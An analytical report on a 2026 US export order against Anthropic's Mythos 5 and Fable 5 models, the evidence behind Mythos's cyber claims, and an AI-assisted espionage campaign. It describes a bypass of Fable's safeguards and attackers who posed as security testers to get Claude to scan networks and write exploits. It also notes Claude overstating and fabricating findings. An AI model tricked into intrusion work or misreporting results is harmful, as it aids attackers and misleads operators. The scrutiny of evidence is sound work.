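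A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Perhaps Amodei refused to withdraw the model but not to work on it, and each side remembers the part that favors its account. Sacks's more important claim is that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon must be serious. This would be hard to dispute if the bypass had opened up all of Mythos's capabilities, but even the people who described Amazon's report to Axios said only that it reached "portions" of Mythos. Stamos also said that Amazon was not claiming Fable could search a whole operating system for flaws.

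Stamos organised the experts' open letter against the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted over 40 signatories by Sunday evening, among them security executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. The signatories wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, older Anthropic models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could all do the same thing, and that the order had hurt defenders "without any real risk to justify it". They know the field and may well have been right, but they ruled out a risk based on a report they hadn't read. They had accused the government of roughly the same mistake when it claimed there was one.

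### Why the government acted

The official explanation for the order is the bypass. The timing supports this, as does the fact that officials lifted the order after Anthropic changed its safeguards. But the bypass doesn't explain the order's scope well. Mythos 5 was already the version with fewer safeguards, so a way past Fable's safeguards was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from the organisations that were supposed to have it.

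Concern about China explains that better. The White House told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that it had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. They also report that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Other press accounts named the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. Anthropic said that it had quickly cut off a telecoms company when asked, and that the White House never raised Chinese access when they discussed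 the bypass.

Officials themselves offered a third explanation, that Anthropic had annoyed them. One source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said none of this would have happened if the company had moved to repair the model or pause access. Another told Axios that the solution might be an "attitude fix". These remarks are good evidence of how officials felt, but they are odd things to say about an emergency, because a company's politeness does not make a dangerous model safer.

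Some people suspected that the order was revenge for Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, which had blacklisted the company in February. Sacks and a White House official both denied it. The suspicion had some basis, since a court later found that the February measures were retaliation, and President Trump was involved in both decisions. He ordered federal agencies to drop Anthropic in February, and Lutnick acted at his direction in June, according to Axios. But revenge doesn't easily explain why the government reversed the June order within three weeks. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. That suggests a general worry about models this strong. An administration official had made a similar point to Axios, saying that other existing models fell below the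 bar Mythos had set.

The most likely explanation combines the first two, with security officials already wanting controls because of who had Mythos and Jassy's call giving them an occasion to act. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, came close to saying this in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He also said that no other department had conducted a review and that the law did not require one. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a different part of Commerce that tests AI models. Officials have not published the evaluation or its date, but if they began it after the call, they had less than a day to complete it.

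### The case for acting on evidence nobody can show

There is a serious argument for what the government did, whatever the motive. A working bypass is short and easy to copy, so publishing it to justify an order would give it to attackers. Waiting for outside experts to agree would leave the model available in the meantime. A wrongful suspension is also the less serious mistake, because a government can end it with a letter but can't undo an attack on a power grid. Food regulators reason the same way when they recall lettuce before laboratory tests are finished.

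A small calculation shows how strong this can be. All the figures are illustrative. Suppose a short suspension costs $1 billion in lost work, and that if the danger is real and nobody acts, attackers will do $50 billion of damage. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, and *f* the share of the damage that a suspension would prevent. Suspending the model is worthwhile when

*p* × *f* × $50 billion > $1 billion.

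If the suspension would prevent all the damage, *f* is 1 and the government should act whenever *p* is above 2 per cent. At 5 per cent, it would be wrong nineteen times out of twenty, but acting would still be worthwhile because it would avoid an expected loss of $2.5 billion at a cost of $1 billion. A danger that intelligence analysts call "very unlikely" could therefore justify the suspension.

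The weak point in this calculation is *f*. If attackers can get nine-tenths of the same help from other models, the suspension prevents only a tenth of the damage. The expected saving at a 5 per cent probability then falls to $250 million, and the government needs a probability above 20 per cent to justify acting. This is the baseline problem from the burglary test, and officials published no comparison with other models.

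Anthropic did make a baseline comparison. *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, even the far weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, but anyone who has Amazon's report could repeat them. According to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers had also tried Opus, so their report may contain part of a baseline.

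A defender of the order could reasonably reply that the risk depends on what people could reach with the *next* bypass, and that a narrow hole found within days of the launch is some evidence that a wider one exists. Fable's safeguards restricted access to Mythos-level abilities, and GPT-5.5 had no comparable abilities to restrict. This raises both *p* and *f*, by an amount that depends on how often narrow bypasses lead to broad ones. Anthropic says that outside and internal testers spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal bypass, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. But it also expects that somebody will eventually find one, and it thinks perfect resistance is probably impossible for any company. If a narrow bypass justifies a shutdown, then, it would justify one for almost every model.

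The $1 billion figure is also doubtful, because some of the people who lost access repair software. A flaw that a defender would have found on 15 June stayed open longer, while attackers still had the other models. If this doubles the cost of the suspension, the threshold rises from 2 to 4 per cent in the first case and from 20 to 40 per cent in the second.

Officials supply *p* and the $50 billion themselves. They would usually be blamed much more for an attack than for an unnecessary shutdown, so their estimates can drift upwards without anyone lying. Under the formula, a large enough imagined disaster would justify anything. Anthropic has the opposite incentive. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the company had recently filed for a stock-market listing, and investors would dislike a product that the government can switch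 off.

The need for secrecy also justifies less than officials claimed. It is a reason to keep the bypass out of the newspapers, but not to give Anthropic only a spoken summary, since Amazon had already told the company about the bypass and Anthropic had to repair it.

### Whether the quick reversal settles it

The order lasted eighteen days, so the harm it did looks small in hindsight, but nobody knew on 12 June that it would be short. Herrera and Nolan report that talks had reached an impasse by the following Tuesday. An official deciding whether to suspend a model should estimate the harm from how long he expects the suspension to last, with some allowance for the chance that it lasts longer. A government may also have a good excuse for secrecy on the first evening, but it has less of one after two weeks of tests.

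The reversal also doesn't show whether the danger was real. Officials would have lifted the order if Anthropic had fixed something dangerous, or if they had gradually realised there was little to fix. The accounts of the fix don't settle which happened. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate and made it do more. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, but they give very different impressions of the safeguards in place on 12 June, and each source has a reason to tell it that way.

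To repair Fable, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Fable then passes the blocked request to Opus 4.8, which, according to Anthropic's own tests, can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. If those tests are right, the repair did what the government wanted but hardly reduced the danger.

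The order did have a lasting drawback. Anthropic concedes that the classifier wrongly flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Moussouris argues in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the burden falls on the organisations that most need AI's help, most of which will never qualify for Mythos. She does not measure how much this slows them, and Anthropic has promised to reduce the errors, so the size of the drawback is unknown.

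### How courts treat such claims

Judges have considered a similar problem in the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In February and March 2026, the government designated it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers who might sabotage what they sell. The government based the designation partly on a capability claim that Anthropic could access its models after the Pentagon had installed them.

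The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). Judge Rita Lin in California blocked one designation in March. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other while it considered the case, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026).

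Lin gave her full decision on 27 August, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, then examined its evidence. The whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, which officials had written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The government had by then backed away from its claim about access, and nobody still disputed that Anthropic had none, so the remaining reason was that officials did not trust the company.

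Lin also compared the claim with the government's behaviour. Days before the designation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Just after the designation, his department was still negotiating a contract with the company and telling it "we are very close here". Lin concluded that people who really feared sabotage would not act like this. She wrote that national security is not "a blank check" and concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it.

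Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion, with one of the three judges dissenting. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, quote Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority". The majority considered it Hegseth's responsibility to balance the risks of a new technology. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the request was still pending in November.

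The rulings don't strictly contradict each other, because the two statutes differ, but the judges plainly disagree about how closely to examine the government's claims. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues for less scrutiny. Thayer agrees with Lin that the words "national security" can't end a court's review, but thinks she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a reasonable ground for buying from someone else, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do, but a weaker ground for telling every defence contractor to stop dealing with the company.

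A government win in court is therefore weak evidence that a capability claim is true, because the judges may have decided only that the official had the authority to make it. Outside court, readers can still use Lin's two checks, which are whether officials wrote down their reasons before or after they acted and whether they behaved as if they believed those reasons. The June order does poorly on the second check, because officials had helped test Fable 5 before its release and, according to Anthropic, approved it. They may have learned something new on 11 June, but they have not shown what it was.

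### The terms of return

Commerce restored access in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, writing that talks had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. Sobhan reports that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or the company does not keep these commitments.

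In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), Lutnick credited the decision to the export bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Two weeks later, the bureau's head told Congress that assessment was another office's job.

Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to its strongest models and their safeguards, lend them technical staff and computing power, and tell officials quickly about significant bypasses. Those testers should have better evidence next time, but the promises don't require anyone to publish it.

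The two sides did not agree on a scale for rating how serious a bypass is. Anthropic published a draft scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria, and the last column below applies them to the Amazon bypass, using what Anthropic and Moussouris have disclosed.

| Criterion | What raises the score | The Amazon bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The bypass gives far more help than existing tools | Low, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
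| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Apparently low |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes little effort or skill | Unclear; people still did part of the work |
| Discoverability | Anybody can find or look up the technique | Low at first, high once the press had described it |

The first criterion is effectively a baseline comparison. If officials had applied it on 12 June, they would at least have had to ask what GPT-5.5 could do. The draft doesn't say who should do the scoring, and Anthropic and Sacks would have scored this bypass very differently. It also sets no score at which a government should step in, so two people could agree on every score in the table and still disagree about the export order.

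## Anthropic's claims for Mythos Preview

According to *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (Singh and Dastin, 2026), Fortune reported on Mythos's advanced capabilities and security risks in March 2026, before Anthropic announced the model, and shares in security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks fell sharply. Anthropic published its technical evidence on 7 April, when it launched Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing.

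Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the two security firms whose shares had fallen. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), over 40 more got access, and the company set aside up to $100 million in free usage. After that, members would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

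*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a post by Anthropic's own researchers (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), contains the detailed claims. Many of them concern "zero-days", vulnerabilities that a program's developers don't yet know about.

| Claim on 7 April | What an outsider could check that day |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-days | A handful of examples; developers had fixed fewer than 1% |
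| They included some in every major operating system and web browser | Fixes for OpenBSD, FreeBSD and Linux; nothing on browsers |
| It wrote working exploits with no human help after the first instruction | One zero-day exploit and two for old Linux flaws, all described in detail |
| It wrote 181 working exploits for Firefox flaws, where the older Opus 4.6 had managed two | Only a footnote saying that the test left out some of the browser's defences |
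| Engineers with no security training asked for an exploit overnight and had one by morning | Nothing |
| It wrote exploits in hours that expert testers said would take them weeks | Nothing |

The post's summary claims slightly more than its details support. The summary says the model can find *and exploit* zero-days in every major operating system, but Carlini and colleagues describe exploits for FreeBSD, Linux and "most other major operating systems", which leaves at least one out. The Linux exploits also required an account on the machine. The model found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but had not exploited any of them after several thousand scans.

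Policy institutes repeated the summary. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank, states as fact that the model "autonomously identified and exploited" zero-days in every major operating system and browser. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urges policymakers to treat Mythos as a national security risk requiring urgent action, though it cites independent evaluations as well as Anthropic's own. Anthropic also said at the launch that it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with the US government. The contrast between hours and weeks appeared again in June in Senator Warner's account of the NSA's classified test. General Rudd may have been describing his own agency's result, but the comparison had already been public for two months.

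### The published examples

Readers could learn most about a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on many servers. The system's file-sharing service copied up to 400 bytes of a stranger's message into a space with room for 96, and the overflow let an attacker anywhere on the internet take complete control of the machine. Carlini and colleagues give most of the test conditions. The model had the source code and a short instruction, and it worked through hundreds of files over several hours without help.

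FreeBSD's developers independently confirmed the flaw in an advisory published on 26 March, before the launch. AISLE, a company that sells a competing system, lists that advisory among three that credit Nicholas Carlini, two of them as "Nicholas Carlini using Claude". This supports the claims about what the flaw was, who found it and when, but the developers couldn't have known how much of the work the model did alone.

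The OpenBSD bug is subtler and less dangerous. OpenBSD compared the numbers on incoming messages by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign of the result. If two numbers are about 2³¹ apart, the subtraction overflows and the sign flips, so a single number can count as both too low and too high. The system then tries to write to memory that isn't there and crashes. An attacker could use this to knock machines offline, but not to get into them. The successful run cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand, which together cost nearly $20,000. Carlini and colleagues point this out, but people tend to drop such details first when they relay a result.

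People also did more of the browser work than the phrase "no human help" suggests. The model found the flaws and built the first exploits by itself, and the researchers then "worked with" it to make the exploits more severe.

### How a cryptographic commitment works

Anthropic couldn't describe flaws that developers had not yet fixed, so it published cryptographic commitments to some of them. A commitment lets somebody prove later that they had a document earlier, without showing it in the meantime. It works like this:

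1. The researchers write up the flaw, or save the exploit, in a file.
2. They run the file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. Anthropic used SHA-3, in a version that gives 56 characters. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string.
3. They publish the string and keep the file secret.
4. Once developers have fixed the flaw, the researchers publish the file.
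5. Anybody can run the file through the same function. If the result matches the published string, the file existed, word for word, when the string came out.

The method relies on two properties of the function. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the file, so attackers learn nothing from it. The researchers also cannot prepare two files with the same string and choose between them later, because finding such a pair would take about 2¹¹² attempts for a string of this length, far more than any computer could make.

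A commitment proves nothing until somebody opens it. As Carlini and colleagues say in a footnote, the files "could be empty". Even then, it shows only that the text existed by a certain date, not whether a model or a person found the flaw, or how many attempts that took. Developers or other experts still have to confirm that the flaw is real and serious. The April post also has only 15 commitments, for about a dozen findings, so opening all of them would provide little evidence for the claim of "thousands".

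In May, Anthropic started a much larger ledger, which had 7,349 entries by 2 November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each string covers a standard record that includes a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and its severity ratings at the time. This improves on the April strings because Anthropic can't quietly change a rating after a developer disagrees with it. Withdrawn entries also stay on the list.

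The dates are weaker evidence. The "date committed" comes from the company's own records, and Anthropic (2026) says on the dashboard that it can be earlier than the date the string was computed or put online. Outsiders can therefore verify a commitment's age only from the first copy that one of them saved. Some do keep such copies. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a public mailing list, reproduced the first totals the day after they appeared, including 1,596 flaws reported to developers.

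### How many of the flaws were real and serious

By November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Security firms working for Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 per cent as real. Developers had received 5,087 reports and fixed 629 of the flaws. These totals cover all Claude models, not only Mythos Preview, and Anthropic calls the number of fixes the more reliable measure.

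So the models probably did find thousands of real flaws, but later checks weakened the claim that they were serious. In April, contractors had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of them. Carlini and colleagues extrapolated from these to over a thousand critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. Six weeks later, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical and agreed that 62 per cent were that serious, according to Anthropic's update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Applying that rate to all 6,202 flaws with such ratings still gives nearly 3,900.

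Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at findings in the ledger that both the model and the developers had rated. The model rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the developers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. Developers may be inclined to play down flaws in their own work, and those who published a rating may not be typical. But developers also know best whether an attacker can reach the faulty code.

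Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a seller of vulnerability data, seems to have checked the ledger more closely than anyone else. In June, *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) noted that the famous FreeBSD flaw was missing from the ledger, though it has since appeared. Nearly five months into the project, Garrity counted 202 fixed flaws in the ledger, while the dashboard showed 421. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after finding that many reports were duplicates. These problems are a reason not to rely on any single total, though they don't suggest that the flaws were imaginary.

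The best evidence of what such totals mean comes from curl, a tool that billions of devices use to transfer data. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), published in May by the project's leader, reports that a Mythos scan produced five findings, of which one was a vulnerability. Stenberg had been complaining about worthless AI-written reports at the start of the year (heise online, *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*), so he was hard to impress. Several other AI scanners had also already checked curl, which left less for Mythos to find.

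In November another Anthropic service, whose model Stenberg doesn't know, sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the team accepted five as vulnerabilities and 36 as ordinary bugs, and rejected four. If any real defect counts as a "true positive", 91 per cent of the reports qualify, close to the rate on Anthropic's dashboard. If only security flaws accepted by the program's maintainers count, 11 per cent do, though the curl team had recently raised its standards and Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity. The meaning of a figure such as "94 per cent confirmed" therefore depends on whether reviewers were confirming defects or security flaws.

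### The AI Security Institute's tests

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In one kind of test, a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level tasks. No model had completed a task at that level before April 2025.

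The second kind of test was closer to a real attack. AISI simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full control, and estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. Opus 4.6, the next best model, never finished and averaged 16 steps.

The model began with access to the network and an explicit instruction to attack it. The network had no active defenders and no defensive software, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to "small, weakly defended" systems that an attacker has already entered, and said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

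The absence of defenders matters a great deal when interpreting "3 out of 10". An attacker with a 30 per cent success rate who can keep trying will probably succeed, because the chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. If somebody is watching the network, the first failure may end the attack. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

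In this first round, the model couldn't finish a second network, which imitated an industrial plant. In later tests it did, again in 3 of 10 attempts.

### Epoch AI's review

The fullest outside assessment is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published on 11 June 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It assesses the claims about finding flaws and exploiting them separately, and reaches a different verdict on each.

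To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were roughly equal, partly because a few testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one Glasswing members received.

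*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the newer benchmarks that contributed a lot to this lead. ExploitBench has 41 old flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model receives the faulty version and the repair, so it knows where the flaw is and only has to exploit it. Mythos Preview got full control of the program in 21 of the 41 cases, and no other model did so in any of them with the same set-up. In ExploitGym, with some standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of 898 flaws within two hours, against 15 for Opus 4.6. The benchmark's designers told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70 per cent of those flaws can be exploited in this way, so Mythos Preview exploited a larger share of the exploitable flaws than its raw score suggests.

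Academics designed both benchmarks, but Anthropic ran the trials of its own models. For ExploitBench, it gave the transcripts to the designers, who verified them. This arrangement provides weaker evidence than AISI's, but much stronger evidence than a number in a launch post.

Epoch AI was much less sure how much Mythos Preview helps with finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But these organisations had just received a share of $100 million in free usage and had a strong reason to look for flaws. Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6, but the comparison doesn't show how many Opus 4.6 would have found with the same effort. Epoch AI concluded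 that the practical gain was unclear, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lay in fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws matter. Fewer false alarms could save a lot of time, because people take so long to check each report.

### Finding the same flaws with smaller models

Sceptics often cite an experiment that Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, describes in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He gave the faulty FreeBSD code to eight cheap models, and all eight found the flaw. The smallest cost 11 cents per million tokens.

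Fort gave the small models only the function that contained the flaw and told them which part of it came from the network. Mythos Preview had started with the whole system. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes how widely critics quoted the result and how much help the small models had. Fort had said clearly that he was not testing whether they could search a whole program.

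A reader then asked how the models would respond to the repaired code. Fort tested six of them three times each, and three reported a flaw every time in both versions, so their success on the faulty version is no evidence of skill. Only one model was right every time. Finding the OpenBSD flaw requires following the arithmetic of the overflow. Most of the models failed to find it even when given the relevant code, although one small model worked it out completely.

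Fort's second experiment, in *System Over Model* (Fort), was fairer. He built a simple scanner and gave six models the entire 1,653-line FreeBSD file without pointing to the function. Five of the six found the flaw in at least two of three runs and never reported it in the repaired version. He then ran one of OpenAI's cheapest models over some 35,000 files of FreeBSD's core code. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic checks, and people using AI assistants reviewed the best 30 or 40 and found several real bugs that nobody had reported. His experiments that weekend cost under $100 in total.

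This is decent evidence that cheap models can find serious flaws when somebody builds a good system around them. It doesn't quite show that they would have found this one, because Fort chose the file knowing what was in it. In a scan of the whole system before the repair, someone would have read the finding only if it ranked near the top of those hundreds. His models also didn't produce a working exploit, and Epoch AI found the larger jump in producing exploits.

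### The seller's interest

Anthropic had much to gain from an impressive claim. It was about to charge for the model, it was hiring, and the announcement put it at the centre of a coalition with most of the large technology companies. The security writer Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and objected that the company withheld details and in effect asked people to trust it. An expert quoted by Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, complained that the test conditions and the role of humans were unclear, which was a fair complaint about most of the findings.

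Schneier went further and wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. The evidence doesn't support that much confidence either way, because nobody has tested Mythos Preview and its rivals on the same large programs, with the same budget and reviewers, and counted the flaws each found.

Many of the confirmations also come from people with a stake. Glasswing's members received free usage, and some of them sell security products. Anthropic hired the firms that review its findings. AISI and the volunteers who maintain open-source software have less reason to flatter the company. Their findings conflict less than they appear to, because they tested different abilities. AISI was impressed by the model's ability to carry out an attack, while Stenberg's team was not impressed by its ability to find new flaws in a program that other tools had already searched.

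Anthropic's behaviour is some evidence that it believes its claims. It kept a product off the open market for two months and gave away a lot of computing time, which would be an expensive bluff, though scarcity is also good marketing. The outside evidence on exploitation is now strong enough that the company's motives hardly matter for that claim. They still matter for the claim about untrained engineers, which would worry a government most because it implies that far more people could carry out attacks. AISI and the benchmark designers tested the model working alone, so their results don't show how much it helps untrained engineers. Testing that would take a comparison group working without the model.

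## Hacking campaigns said to be run by AI

AISI designed its tests of Mythos Preview, so it knew how much help the model had. Investigators of a real attack have to infer this afterwards from the traces they can see. An early attempt was Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, five months before Mythos Preview came out.

In mid-September the company had noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its tool for programmers, and spent ten days tracing the accounts involved. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the tool against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It confirmed "a handful" of break-ins, and VentureBeat put the number at four.

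People chose the targets and built a program that divided each attack into small tasks and passed them to copies of Claude. They told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. Claude then searched the targets' networks for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. It stopped for human approval before exploiting a flaw, using stolen passwords to move further into a network, or carrying out the final removal of data. Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign and that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

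### What the percentage counts

Anthropic never gave a unit for its figure of 80 to 90 per cent. In the full report, it wrote that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the "tactical work", while people contributed 10 to 20 per cent of "total effort". In the shorter web version, it wrote that the AI performed 80 to 90 per cent of "the campaign". These are different quantities, since choosing whom to attack is part of a campaign but isn't tactical work.

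The company based its estimate on the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. Requests that arrive several times a second are good evidence that a program is sending them, but little can be inferred from them about how long people worked elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only what happened on Claude. It had no way to time the group's work on the framework or its discussions about what to steal. Its estimate of "total effort" therefore leaves out an unknown amount of human effort.

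Two examples in the report do give times. Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and its operators spent two to ten minutes on the task. Claude took two to six hours to extract a database, and the operators spent five to twenty minutes. On these figures, the operators accounted for between 1 and 14 per cent of the combined time. But an hour of Claude's time is not comparable with an hour of an experienced hacker's, because attackers can run as many copies of Claude as they can pay for.

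An invented example shows how much the model's share of the work depends on the unit used to measure it. Suppose a group attacks one company in 1,000 actions. The model performs 900, mostly scans and attempted log-ins, which would take a skilled person two minutes each, or 30 hours in total. People perform the other 100 in 70 hours. They spend 60 hours building the framework and 10 choosing the target, checking the model's results and approving its next steps. Five of the people's actions are critical decisions.

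| Measure | Model | People | Model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Skilled human time, saved or spent | 30 hours | 70 hours | 30% |
| Critical decisions | 0 | 5 | 0% |

A press officer could truthfully use any of the three percentages. The percentage for skilled time is probably the most useful for judging whether such attacks will become more common, because skilled people are scarce, while actions take little effort.

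The model's low share of skilled time in a first attack is only slightly reassuring, though, because that share can rise without the model becoming more capable. If the group reuses its framework against 30 companies, the model saves 900 hours, while people spend 60 hours on the framework and 300 on everything else. The model's share rises from 30 to 71 per cent. If the people's work consists of approvals that take a few minutes, as in Anthropic's two examples, the share could exceed 90 per cent. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's figure is too high or too low as a measure of skilled time.

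Counting actions also credits the model with work that older software does. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available tools such as network scanners and password crackers. A scanner with no AI can send thousands of requests unattended. Measuring uplift would require knowing how long the same group would have needed with the same tools and no model. Anthropic said only that a human team would have needed "vast amounts of time".

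The company also corrected its claim that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, changing it the next day to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", which is a far lower rate. SecurityWeek repeated the original claim.

Anthropic itself made the first important change to the claim when it dropped the word "tactical" from the web version. Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* (2025) kept the word. The law firm Paul, Weiss wrote that Claude had executed 80 to 90 per cent "of the operation independently", and SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) applied the figure to the "intrusion lifecycle". VentureBeat dropped the lower end of the range and reported that the hackers had automated 90 per cent of the campaign.

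### The missing traces

Security specialists objected less to the percentage than to the lack of evidence they could use to check the claims. After an intrusion, investigators usually publish "indicators of compromise", traces such as the attackers' tools or the addresses of the computers they used. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that another organisation that finds the same traces can infer that the same campaign hit it too. Anthropic's report contained none. The researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the omission, and another researcher, Daniel Card, called the whole thing "a marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. A consultant quoted by The Stack judged it "90% Flex 10% Value".

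Anthropic said it had notified the affected organisations and the authorities, and had shared information with them where appropriate, so the people who most needed the traces may have received them privately. SC Media added that verification takes time, because victims may have to finish their own investigations and governments may have to coordinate before naming a culprit. These are reasonable excuses for a thin first report, but weaker ones for leaving out every indicator, since the company had already banned the accounts and was publicly describing the attackers' methods.

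A full set of indicators could have shown that the attacks happened and helped to identify the attackers, but it wouldn't have settled the argument about autonomy, because an address or a piece of software doesn't show whether a person or a model was directing it. To show that, Anthropic would have had to define what it counted as an action and publish the number of actions at each stage, which it could have done without helping attackers much.

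The charge that Anthropic's story was marketing is only partly convincing. A company gains little from telling governments that spies used its product to attack them. But the story advertised Claude's capabilities, and Anthropic used it to urge security teams to adopt AI for defence.

The report's most useful admission, which also counts against its headline, is that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check all its results carefully. Some of that checking was automatic, but any done by hand counts as human work and fits poorly with reviews lasting two to ten minutes. The web version is again milder, describing the errors only as occasional. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton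 of human work* reports that Anthropic agreed with outside experts that effective attacks of this kind still needed skilled people.

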